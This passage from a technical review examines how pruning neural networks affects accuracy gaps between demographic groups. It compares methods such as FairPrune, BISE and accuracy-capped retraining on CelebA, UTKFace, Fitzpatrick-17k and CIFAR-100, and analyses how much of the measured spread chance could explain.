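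weight of an image = θ + (1 − p)^γ,

where p is the probability that the dense model gave to the correct class, θ is the minimum weight and γ controls how quickly the weight rises as p falls. One of their ResNet-18 experiments used θ = 0.3 and γ = 1. An image with p = 0.95 then has a weight of 0.35, and one with p = 0.4 has a weight of 0.9. A group with many difficult images automatically counts for more, so the method needs no group labels.

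The loss function also trains the pruned network to match the dense model's probabilities on images the dense model classified correctly, and to predict the true label on the others. This is a form of knowledge distillation that avoids copying the dense model's mistakes.

Meyer and Wong tested the loss on hair-colour classification in CelebA with AutoBot, a pruning method that learns which filters the network doesn't need. They measured AUC, which here is the chance that the model scores a random blond person above a random non-blond one.

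| ResNet-18 | AUC, men | AUC, women | Gap | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96.4% | 98.0% | 1.6 points | 11.2 million |
| AutoBot | 87.0% | 94.9% | 7.8 points | 0.19 million |
| AutoBot with the new loss | 94.5% | 97.1% | 2.5 points | 0.35 million |

The new loss improved performance for both men and women compared with ordinary AutoBot, and it narrowed the gap because men improved more. Pruning actually deletes the filters, so the network needs about a twelfth of the original arithmetic. However, the comparison slightly favours the new loss because its network kept more parameters.

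Most of the improvement seems to come from retraining rather than from better choices about which filters to remove. When the researchers used the new targets only during pruning, men's AUC was 90.6%. When they used them in retraining too, it was 94.4%, nearly as high as with the full method. At the highest compression, removing filters at random and retraining normally gave men an AUC of 90.1%, about the same as AutoBot with the new loss (89.7%).

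The new loss had no clear benefit when Meyer and Wong pruned VGG-16 with a gradient-based method, which had not widened the gap much with the ordinary loss. It also made little difference on Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of skin-condition photographs labelled by skin tone, where they trained the networks only on the lightest skin and tested them on medium and dark skin. At the highest compression, gradient-based pruning of ResNet-34 with the ordinary loss narrowed the AUC gap between medium and dark skin from 8.2 points to 4.2, because AUC fell more for medium skin than for dark skin. Meyer and Wong conclude that their loss may limit the bias that pruning adds but won't correct bias already in the dense model.

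They also trained a ResNet-18 on a small CelebA subset with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. With the ordinary loss and the lightest AutoBot pruning they tried, AUC still fell by 6.4 points for men and 3.2 for women, so unequal group sizes can't fully explain the men's larger losses on CelebA.

### Skin-lesion classifiers that are unequal before pruning

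Pruning can also aim to narrow a gap in the dense model. The best-known method of this kind, by Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, removes weights that matter a lot to the better-off group and little to the worse-off one. Its score for a weight θ is

s = ½θ² × (h_worse − β × h_better),

where each h is the second derivative of that group's loss with respect to the weight, and β sets how strongly the method targets the better-off group. FairPrune removes the weights with the lowest scores and doesn't fine-tune the network.

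In the four-weight example, if group B is worse off and β is one third, the scores are about −2.3, −1.3, 1.3 and 5.7, so FairPrune removes weights 1 and 2. The remaining weights hold 80% of the total importance for group B but only 15% for group A.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a VGG-11 network with two datasets. They divided Fitzpatrick-17k's 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions into light skin (types 1 to 3 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale) and dark skin (types 4 to 6). The dense (unpruned) model was more accurate on dark skin. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions but, according to Wu and colleagues, no skin-tone labels, so they compared women and men instead. The table gives average recall at 35% sparsity on Fitzpatrick-17k and 50% on ISIC 2019. "Ordinary" is Optimal Brain Damage, which uses the same kind of second-derivative score but calculates it over all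 groups together.

| Model | Dark skin | Light skin | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 58.1% | 49.5% | 73.3% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 49.4% | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| FairPrune | 51.9% | 47.7% | 67.4% | 67.5% |

FairPrune halved the skin-tone gap, from 8.6 points to 4.2, and nearly eliminated the gender gap. Both gaps shrank because the better-off group lost about 6 points while the worse-off group lost 1 to 2. In a medical setting, this means missing more disease in the better-off group without finding more in the other.

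FairPrune needs group labels for the images used to score the weights. It removes individual weights scattered through the network, and Wu and colleagues report no savings in storage or running time.

*Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Kong, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) builds on FairPrune by pruning whole channels from a FairPrune model. The method removes the channels whose outputs best separate the two groups, on the theory that these cause the bias, and fine-tunes the network after each round. On Fitzpatrick-17k, recall was 57.6% for dark skin, 0.5 points below the dense model, and 50.4% for light skin, 0.9 points above it. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the recovery from FairPrune's losses. On ISIC 2019, using ResNet-18, women lost 2.0 points and men 1.3.

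They emphasise a different measure, which takes the gap in recall between light and dark skin for each condition and averages those gaps. On Fitzpatrick-17k, it was 36.1 points in the dense model, 33.0 with FairPrune and 27.8 with the follow-up. This measure can be far larger than the gap in average recall because differences in opposite directions don't cancel. It is also noisy, since FairPrune's test set had only about 29 images per condition, split between light and dark skin, and chance alone would produce large gaps for many conditions.

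The method also needs group labels and does little to shrink the network. Three rounds pruned only about 30 channels from the last convolutional layer, and Paxton and colleagues say the method masks these channels without deleting them.

In a 2025 study, Paxton and colleagues removed filters that seemed to respond to the surrounding skin instead of the lesion. They deleted 229 filters from a VGG-11 trained on ISIC 2019 and then retrained it. The gap in recall between light and dark skin, averaged across conditions, fell from 6.7 points to 5.1, and accuracy rose from 78% to 79%. The pruned network had 16% fewer parameters and needed 8% less arithmetic. With a vision transformer, the best version lowered the gap from 7.4 points to 6.2 but removed less than 1% of the parameters. Another version raised the gap to 10.0 points.

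Paxton and colleagues don't give accuracies for each group, so it's unclear whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost. They also say ISIC 2019 includes Fitzpatrick skin types, which contradicts Wu and colleagues. Pruning requires no skin-tone labels, but the measured gaps depend on them.

Paxton and colleagues' figures for the channel-pruning method of Kong and colleagues suggest that chance may have a large effect on the gap. Masking 229 channels gave a gap of 5.3 points, and deleting 229 gave 9.4. Masking a channel should have almost the same effect on the predictions as deleting it, so most of this 4.1-point difference may come from randomness in retraining. The difference is much larger than the 1.6-point improvement that Paxton and colleagues report for their own method.

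The September 2026 study *FairCompressAgent* tested whether such methods can also save storage. Its language model chooses pruning, quantization, low-rank factorization or certain combinations of them, and uses measured results to decide what to try next. Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of weights with two thinner ones. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, while two tables of 4,096 by 512 have about 4.2 million in total.

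The experiments used VGG-11 on Fitzpatrick-17k, and light skin was again the worse-off group. One request was for average precision to fall by at most 1 point and for the average gap in recall for each condition not to grow. None of the eight settings that used only pruning met it. They also saved no storage, because the software still stored each removed weight as a zero.

The selected model used low-rank factorization, which reduced storage by 59.5%. On the held-out test set, average precision rose from 52.8% to 53.6% and the gap fell from 26.5 points to 25.6. These small improvements may come from two extra passes of fine-tuning that the dense model did not receive. Without separate accuracies for each group, we can't tell which groups improved. The method also needs group labels for scoring. None of the 40 settings met a stricter requirement of a gap below 20 points.

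### Less biased subnetworks inside ordinary models

Pruning seems more promising when the gap comes from a misleading cue, such as the link between gender and blond hair in CelebA. In a March 2026 study, De Moura Matos and colleagues searched for a less biased subnetwork inside a trained model without changing its weights. This raised accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7% on a CelebA test set without that link.

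The method, called BISE, gives each filter a number m that starts at zero. The filter stays on if m is zero or more and switches off if m is negative. Training adjusts only these numbers, 3,840 of them in a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

Two terms guide the choice. The first is the classification loss, with each combination of gender and hair colour weighted so that all four count equally:

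weight of an image = 1 / (4 × its combination's share of the training images).

Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so each has a weight of about 29, compared with about 0.6 for a non-blond man. The second term is a penalty that increases with how accurately an extra classifier predicts gender from the network's internal features.

The accuracy gain seems to come mostly from the weighting. On digits with misleading background colours, learning the switches without the weighting or the penalty gave 91.9% accuracy. Adding only the weighting raised it to 96.0%, while adding only the penalty gave 91.1%. The penalty mainly led the method to switch off more filters.

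De Moura Matos and colleagues don't give CelebA accuracies by group, but the worse-off groups must have gained if their dense network resembled the one that Hooker and colleagues trained in 2020. That network's accuracies for the four combinations average 78.3%, close to the 76.5% here. A 13.2-point rise in the average means a total of about 53 points across the four. Non-blond people were already so close to 100% that they could have contributed only about 5 of those points. Blond people must have contributed the rest, with blond men gaining at least 29 points.

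A test with two potentially misleading colours on each digit gives separate results by group. Accuracy rose for the worse-off groups, from 30.3% to 44.5% on images where only the left colour was misleading and from 5.2% to 7.7% where both were. It fell for one of the better-off groups, from 97.2% to 88.8% on images where only the right colour was misleading.

On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, BISE raised accuracy for the worst group from 59.6% to 80.4% when an unbiased validation set was used to choose the best version, and to 67.9% without one. BISE also needs labels for the misleading attribute, or estimates of them.

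BISE achieves real compression because it removes whole filters. The CelebA subnetwork needed 55% less arithmetic than the dense model. But the method can only find a good subnetwork if the dense model contains one. When the background colour matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images, the dense model did no better than guessing on unbiased images, and the BISE subnetwork reached only 15.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning the subnetwork with the same weighting raised its accuracy to 60.5%, so in that case the network had to learn better features.

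### Why ordinary pruning can still widen gaps

These results are consistent with the evidence that ordinary pruning can widen gaps. A network with millions of weights contains an enormous number of subnetworks, and some will have smaller gaps between groups than the dense model. Finding one usually requires a score or a loss designed for that purpose. On ISIC 2019, at the same 50% sparsity, Optimal Brain Damage widened the gender gap in recall from 4.9 points to 5.6, while FairPrune reduced it to 0.1.

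Whether pruning can narrow a gap also depends on what causes it. If a network makes mistakes on blond men because it uses gender as a cue, removing the filters that encode gender can help them. But when the network has learned too little about a group's faces, removing filters can't add what is missing and may delete the little it has learned. The methods that narrowed an existing gap also removed fewer weights, at most about 68% in the FairPrune and CelebA experiments. Many of the clearest cases of widening come from sparsities of 90% or more, where it is much harder to avoid removing weights that a group's accuracy depends on.

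A narrower gap can also hide unequal damage. On Fitzpatrick-17k, FairPrune cost dark skin 6.2 points of recall and light skin only 1.8.

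## Retraining with a limit on each group's accuracy loss

Hashemizadeh and colleagues use ordinary magnitude pruning to choose which weights to remove, but change the retraining. They limit how far any group's accuracy loss can exceed the loss on the whole dataset. The limits mostly held on the training images, but their effect on new images was small and uneven.

### Why they compare each group with its own dense accuracy

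The equal-loss remedy proposed by Tran and colleagues doesn't account for how accurate the dense network was on each group. Hashemizadeh and colleagues object that it therefore doesn't directly address the harm done by pruning. They instead limit each group's excess accuracy gap, which is the group's accuracy drop minus the overall drop. This limit is also easy to interpret. If the cap is 3 points and overall accuracy falls by 2 points, no group's accuracy may fall by more than 5 points.

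Limiting each group's accuracy loss does not address accuracy gaps already present in the dense network. The dense network for UTKFace correctly classified 90.6% of White faces in the test set but only 29.2% of faces labelled "Others", not much better than guessing among five race codes. A pruned network could stay within every group's limit and still have that 61-point gap.

The caps apply only to groups that lose more accuracy than average, so a group may do much better than the rest. Hashemizadeh and colleagues also tried limiting the difference between the largest and smallest group accuracy losses. That worked with five groups on UTKFace but failed with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They think it failed because only the two most extreme groups influence training at any moment.

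### How the caps work

The method first measures the dense network's accuracy on each group's training images and gives every group a multiplier of zero. It then repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. Record whether each prediction is right, keeping the 40 most recent results for each group.
2. Use those results to estimate each group's excess accuracy gap.
3. Raise a group's multiplier if its gap is above the cap, and lower it if the gap is below.
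4. Update the network's weights, giving extra importance to groups with positive multipliers.

The rule for the multiplier is

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (excess accuracy gap − cap)).

For UTKFace at 90% sparsity, with groups defined by race and gender, the step size was 0.001 and the cap was 3 points. Suppose the dense network classified 99.3% of the training images of men labelled "Others" correctly, and the pruned network got 35 of the last 40 right, or 87.5%. That is a loss of 11.8 points. If overall accuracy fell from 99.8% to 98.1%, a loss of 1.7 points, the excess gap is 10.1 points. Starting from zero, the multiplier becomes

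0 + 0.001 × (0.101 − 0.03) = 0.000071.

If the network later gets 39 of 40 right, the excess gap is 0.1 points and the multiplier falls to 0.000042. A single update has very little effect, but 1,000 updates like the first would bring the multiplier to 0.071.

Training can't use accuracy directly to adjust the weights. A tiny change in a weight usually changes no predictions at all, so the slope of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. The weight updates therefore use a smooth stand-in based on the training loss, and minimise

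overall loss + sum over groups of multiplier × (group's loss − overall loss).

The full stand-in also subtracts the dense network's losses, but these are constants and don't affect the slope. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) limits the loss itself, also because the loss is continuous. Hashemizadeh and colleagues use the loss only to update the weights. They use real accuracy to update the multipliers, so a 3-point cap still refers to 3 points of accuracy.

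In effect, the method reweights the training images. If a group makes up 3.5% of the data and has a multiplier of 0.071, and every other group's multiplier is zero, each image in that group has a weight of 1 − 0.071 + 0.071/0.035, or about three times its original weight.

The method stores recent predictions because small groups rarely appear in a batch. A batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images has on average 1.3 from each class, so a class's accuracy in a single batch would often be 0% or 100%. Using 40 recent results per class gives a steadier estimate, though each result still accounts for 2.5 points. In a test on CIFAR-100 at 95% sparsity, the worst class's excess gap on test images averaged 17.1 points without stored predictions, 14.8 with 40 per class and 16.4 with 80. Results varied enough between runs that these differences may be due to chance.

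The caps added about 2% to the typical training time on CIFAR-100. FairGRAPE, which scores every weight separately for each group, took more than 90 hours on UTKFace with the same type of processor, so Hashemizadeh and colleagues quoted its published FairFace results instead of running it again.

### Results on training and test images

All the figures below except the quoted FairGRAPE result come from networks pruned gradually by magnitude, with the first and last layers left dense. The table shows the spread in accuracy loss between groups, averaged over five runs (three for FairGRAPE). The equal-loss results come from a new version of that remedy with the same kind of memory.

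| Task and sparsity | Retraining | Spread, training | Spread, test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, race and gender groups, 90% | Ordinary | 11.5 points | 8.9 points | 79.6% |
| UTKFace, race and gender groups, 90% | Equal loss | 3.2 | 11.4 | 79.4% |
| UTKFace, race and gender groups, 90% | Caps | 2.4 | 6.0 | 80.2% |
| FairFace, race groups, 99% | Ordinary | 3.9 | 4.2 | 65.2% |
| FairFace, race groups, 99% | Equal loss | 8.8 | 6.0 | 65.1% |
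| FairFace, race groups, 99% | FairGRAPE (quoted) | – | 15.9 | 65.1% |
| FairFace, race groups, 99% | Caps | 3.5 | 4.3 | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, 92.5% | Ordinary | 3.7 | 26.2 | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, 92.5% | Equal loss | 6.7 | 24.2 | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, 92.5% | Caps | 2.4 | 25.0 | 64.8% |

Limiting each group's accuracy loss gave the smallest spread between groups on the training images in all three tasks. On test images, the limits narrowed the spread on UTKFace at this sparsity but made no real difference on FairFace or CIFAR-100.

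FairGRAPE's 15.9 points come from a different dense network and training recipe, so the comparison is only approximate. The recipe clearly matters, since ordinary magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity kept 65.2% accuracy here but only 47.9% in the FairGRAPE experiments. When the networks predicted gender instead of race on FairFace, the test spread was about the same with FairGRAPE (2.3 points), ordinary retraining (2.4) and the caps (2.4).

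The caps held on the training images in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and sparsity. But in six of those 13, ordinary retraining met the same limit without caps. When a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the caps have almost nothing to correct. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, for example, the cap was 1 point, and the worst class's excess gap with ordinary retraining was 0.4 points on training images but 12.9 points on test images.

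The full UTKFace results for predicting race are less favourable than the 90% figures alone. Each cell in the next table gives the test spread, followed by the excess gap of the worst-affected group. "Best checkpoint" means the version saved during ordinary retraining that had the highest overall test accuracy.

| Groups and sparsity | Ordinary, final version | Ordinary, best checkpoint | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|
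| Race, 85% | 7.6, 2.7 | 10.7, 5.2 | 8.4, 2.0 |
| Race, 90% | 6.1, 2.2 | 8.0, 5.3 | 5.2, 1.5 |
| Race, 92.5% | 6.1, 2.5 | 5.7, 3.5 | 8.0, 1.3 |
| Race and gender, 85% | 10.3, 3.4 | 13.0, 5.2 | 12.2, 3.6 |
| Race and gender, 90% | 8.9, 3.1 | 12.0, 6.9 | 6.0, 2.3 |
| Race and gender, 92.5% | 8.8, 3.6 | 7.5, 5.4 | 10.8, 3.3 |

Compared with ordinary retraining, the caps reduced the spread only at 90% sparsity and increased it at 85% and 92.5%. They reduced the worst group's excess gap, which is the quantity they limit, in five of the six cases. This is some evidence that the caps help on new images, but most of the reductions are under a point.

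### What pruning did to the "Others" group

The accuracies by race code for UTKFace at 90% sparsity, with groups defined by race alone, help explain why the training and test results differ.

| Race code | Training: dense, ordinary, caps | Test: dense, ordinary, caps |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8%, 98.6%, 95.7% | 90.6%, 86.5%, 86.6% |
| Black | 99.7%, 99.2%, 95.5% | 87.9%, 83.3%, 84.2% |
| Asian | 99.9%, 99.3%, 96.0% | 88.5%, 84.2%, 85.6% |
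| Indian | 99.8%, 98.9%, 97.1% | 80.7%, 74.6%, 77.7% |
| Others | 99.5%, 89.0%, 98.4% | 29.2%, 28.8%, 29.1% |

The dense network had memorised the "Others" training faces, classifying 99.5% of them correctly but only 29.2% of new ones. Pruning with ordinary retraining reduced accuracy on new faces least for "Others", by 0.4 points, and most for Indian faces, by 6.1 points. Training accuracy misleadingly suggests that "Others" was hurt most, because the pruned network lost about a tenth of its correct answers on that group's training faces.

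The caps then brought training accuracy on "Others" back to 98.4%, partly at the expense of the other groups, but accuracy on new "Others" faces hardly changed. The network had apparently memorised the training faces again without learning anything that helped it classify new ones. Indian faces showed the clearest gain on new images, losing only 3.0 points with the caps. The reason is unclear, since the caps lowered that group's training accuracy. They may have reduced overfitting in general, because overall test accuracy also rose by a point.

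These figures differ from those of Tran and colleagues, who saw accuracy on "Others" drop sharply in their UTKFace experiment. The two studies used different networks and training recipes, which may explain the difference.

### Choosing which version of the network to keep

Engineers often save a network at several points during training and keep the version with the best overall accuracy. On UTKFace with race and gender groups at 90% sparsity, keeping the best version raised test accuracy from 79.6% to 81.0%, but the mean spread also rose from 8.9 points to 12.0. The spread varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the best checkpoints. At 92.5% sparsity, the same practice reduced the spread from 8.8 points to 7.5.

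The excess gap of the worst-affected group is more consistent, as it was larger for the best checkpoint in all six UTKFace cases and more than twice as large in the two at 90% sparsity. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the large groups, so the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy can have low accuracy on a small group.

Hashemizadeh and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the same test images they used to report its accuracy, so the 81.0% is slightly too high. An engineer should choose with a separate validation set, and could first reject any checkpoint in which a group's excess gap is too large, then compare the rest on overall accuracy.

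### How much spread chance alone can produce

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the spread compares the two most extreme of 100 classes. Even if pruning harmed every class equally, chance would make some classes appear to lose much more accuracy than others. The calculation below estimates how much more, assuming every class truly lost 7.7 points, the drop from the dense network's 72.6% to 64.9%.

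If the dense and pruned networks had each classified a different set of 100 images per class, the standard errors of a class's two accuracies would be about 4.5 and 4.8 points, and the standard error of their difference would be 6.5 points. Among 100 independent, normally distributed values, the largest and smallest are typically about 5 standard deviations apart, so chance would produce a spread of about 33 points, more than the 26.2 in the experiment.

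But both networks classify the same images, which removes some of the noise. An image that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference. Let a be the share of images that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right. With n images in the class,

loss = a − b

standard error = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n).

If a class of 100 images loses 10 correct predictions and gains 4, its accuracy falls by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

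Hashemizadeh and colleagues don't report a and b, but separately trained dense networks give an idea of how many predictions change by chance. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, reaching 73.26% accuracy on average. Two runs gave different labels to 26.77% of the test images on average. Of the images that one run classified correctly, the other got 11.42% wrong. About 8.4% of all test images were therefore classified correctly by the first run but not the second, and about as many by the second but not the first, for a total of 16.7%.

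| Assumption | Standard error of a class's loss | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Different test images for each network | 6.5 points | about 33 points |
| Same images, 16.7% change between right and wrong | 4.0 | about 20 |
| Same images, pruning only turns right answers wrong (7.7%) | 2.7 | about 13 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, though the real figure could be higher or lower. A pruned network starts from the dense network's weights, which should make their predictions more alike than those of two separate runs, but heavy pruning changes some of them. Chance could therefore account for much of the 26.2-point spread. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 4 points, the classes' true accuracy losses have a standard deviation of a little over 3 points, not the 5.2 that the raw spread implies.

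Averaging the spread over five runs doesn't remove this noise. A spread is never negative, so chance widens it in every run and the errors can't cancel. Averaging each class's loss over the runs before comparing the classes would be better, but it would still leave the noise from the test images and the dense network, which all the runs share.

Chance matters much less on the training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 of them per class, and at 99.8% accuracy chance alone would produce a spread of only about 1 point. The increase from 3.7 points in training to 26.2 in test therefore overstates how much the real differences between classes grow on new images.

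Small demographic groups have the same problem. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures imply that predictions for about 9% of ImageNet images change between right and wrong from one run to another. At rates between that and CIFAR-100's 16.7%, a group needs roughly 400 to 700 test images for an excess gap of 3 points to be two standard errors from zero. If the group makes up 1% of the dataset, the test set needs 40,000 to 70,000 images.

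With ten groups of 300 test images each, chance alone would produce a spread of about 5 to 7 points at the same rates. UTKFace also has ten groups when race and gender are combined, and its average spreads at 90% sparsity were 8.9 points without the caps and 6.0 with them. The difference is only about 1.9 times its standard error across the five runs. It would help if papers comparing pruned networks reported the number of test images in each group and how many predictions changed in each direction.

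### Attempts to make fairness limits hold on new images

Hashemizadeh and colleagues believe they were the first to document that remedies for unequal pruning losses fail to carry over to new images. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues had already addressed the more general problem in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018). They proposed using the training images to adjust a network's weights and a separate validation set to adjust the multipliers. They prove that how well the limits hold on new data then depends on the size of the validation set and the number of limits, not on the network's complexity.

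For pruning, this would mean filling the memory with predictions on images the network hasn't trained on. The target for "Others" on UTKFace would then be roughly 29%, the dense network's accuracy on new faces, instead of the 99.5% it reaches on training faces it has memorised. The multipliers would respond to accuracy losses that users would notice.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining in *OxonFair*, a toolkit that sets a separate decision threshold for each group using validation data. They compared it with a method from Fairlearn, another toolkit, that enforces fairness on the training data. With three classifiers of tabular records, Fairlearn's method reduced the difference in recall between groups to zero on the training data, but the difference was 7.5 to 11.8 points on test data. With OxonFair's thresholds, the difference on test data was 1.1 to 3.3 points.

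Delaney and colleagues also let an engineer set a minimum recall for each group, which could be just below the dense network's recall. But changing a threshold only changes the score needed for a "yes", so it can't restore a distinction that the pruned network no longer makes. Raising one group's recall this way also usually adds false positives. The method also has to use each person's known or estimated group when it makes a prediction.

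More recent theory suggests that small groups will remain the hardest case. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested ordinary training and three fairness penalties on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-justice records. All four had larger gaps between groups on test data than in training, especially with few training examples, and some of the penalties doubled the difference between the two. Their upper limit on that difference grows with

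1/(n₁ + 2) + 1/(n₂ + 2),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For 1,000 people split equally, this is about 0.004. If one group has 950 people and the other 50, it is about 0.020, five times as large. The result is for gaps in how often the model predicts "yes", not for gaps in accuracy.

The groups used in training don't have to be the ones whose accuracy gap is the concern. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that using other groupings, such as combinations of an attribute and the class label, sometimes made the accuracy gap on test data up to ten times smaller. *FairSAM* (2025) addresses unequal drops in accuracy when images are corrupted, and seeks weights for which small changes raise the loss less. Neither paper involves pruning.

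In *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) alternate between choosing which weights to keep and retraining them, with a fairness penalty at both stages. They report accuracy and fairness competitive with the strongest alternatives after over 94% fewer training steps. Their method limits the accuracy gap between two groups in the pruned network, so it also targets any gap inherited from the dense one. In *Efficient DNN-Powered Software with Fair Sparse Models*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report average fairness improvements of 18% to 38% over four other pruning methods, but these figures are relative, so they don't show how many points of accuracy any group gained.

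Setting the caps on held-out images, as Cotter and colleagues' approach suggests, would test more directly whether the caps can protect groups on images outside the training set, but it would require dividing each group's photographs into training, validation and test sets. A group with 500 photographs might then have only 100 for setting its multiplier and 100 for checking the result, too few to measure a 3-point excess gap reliably.
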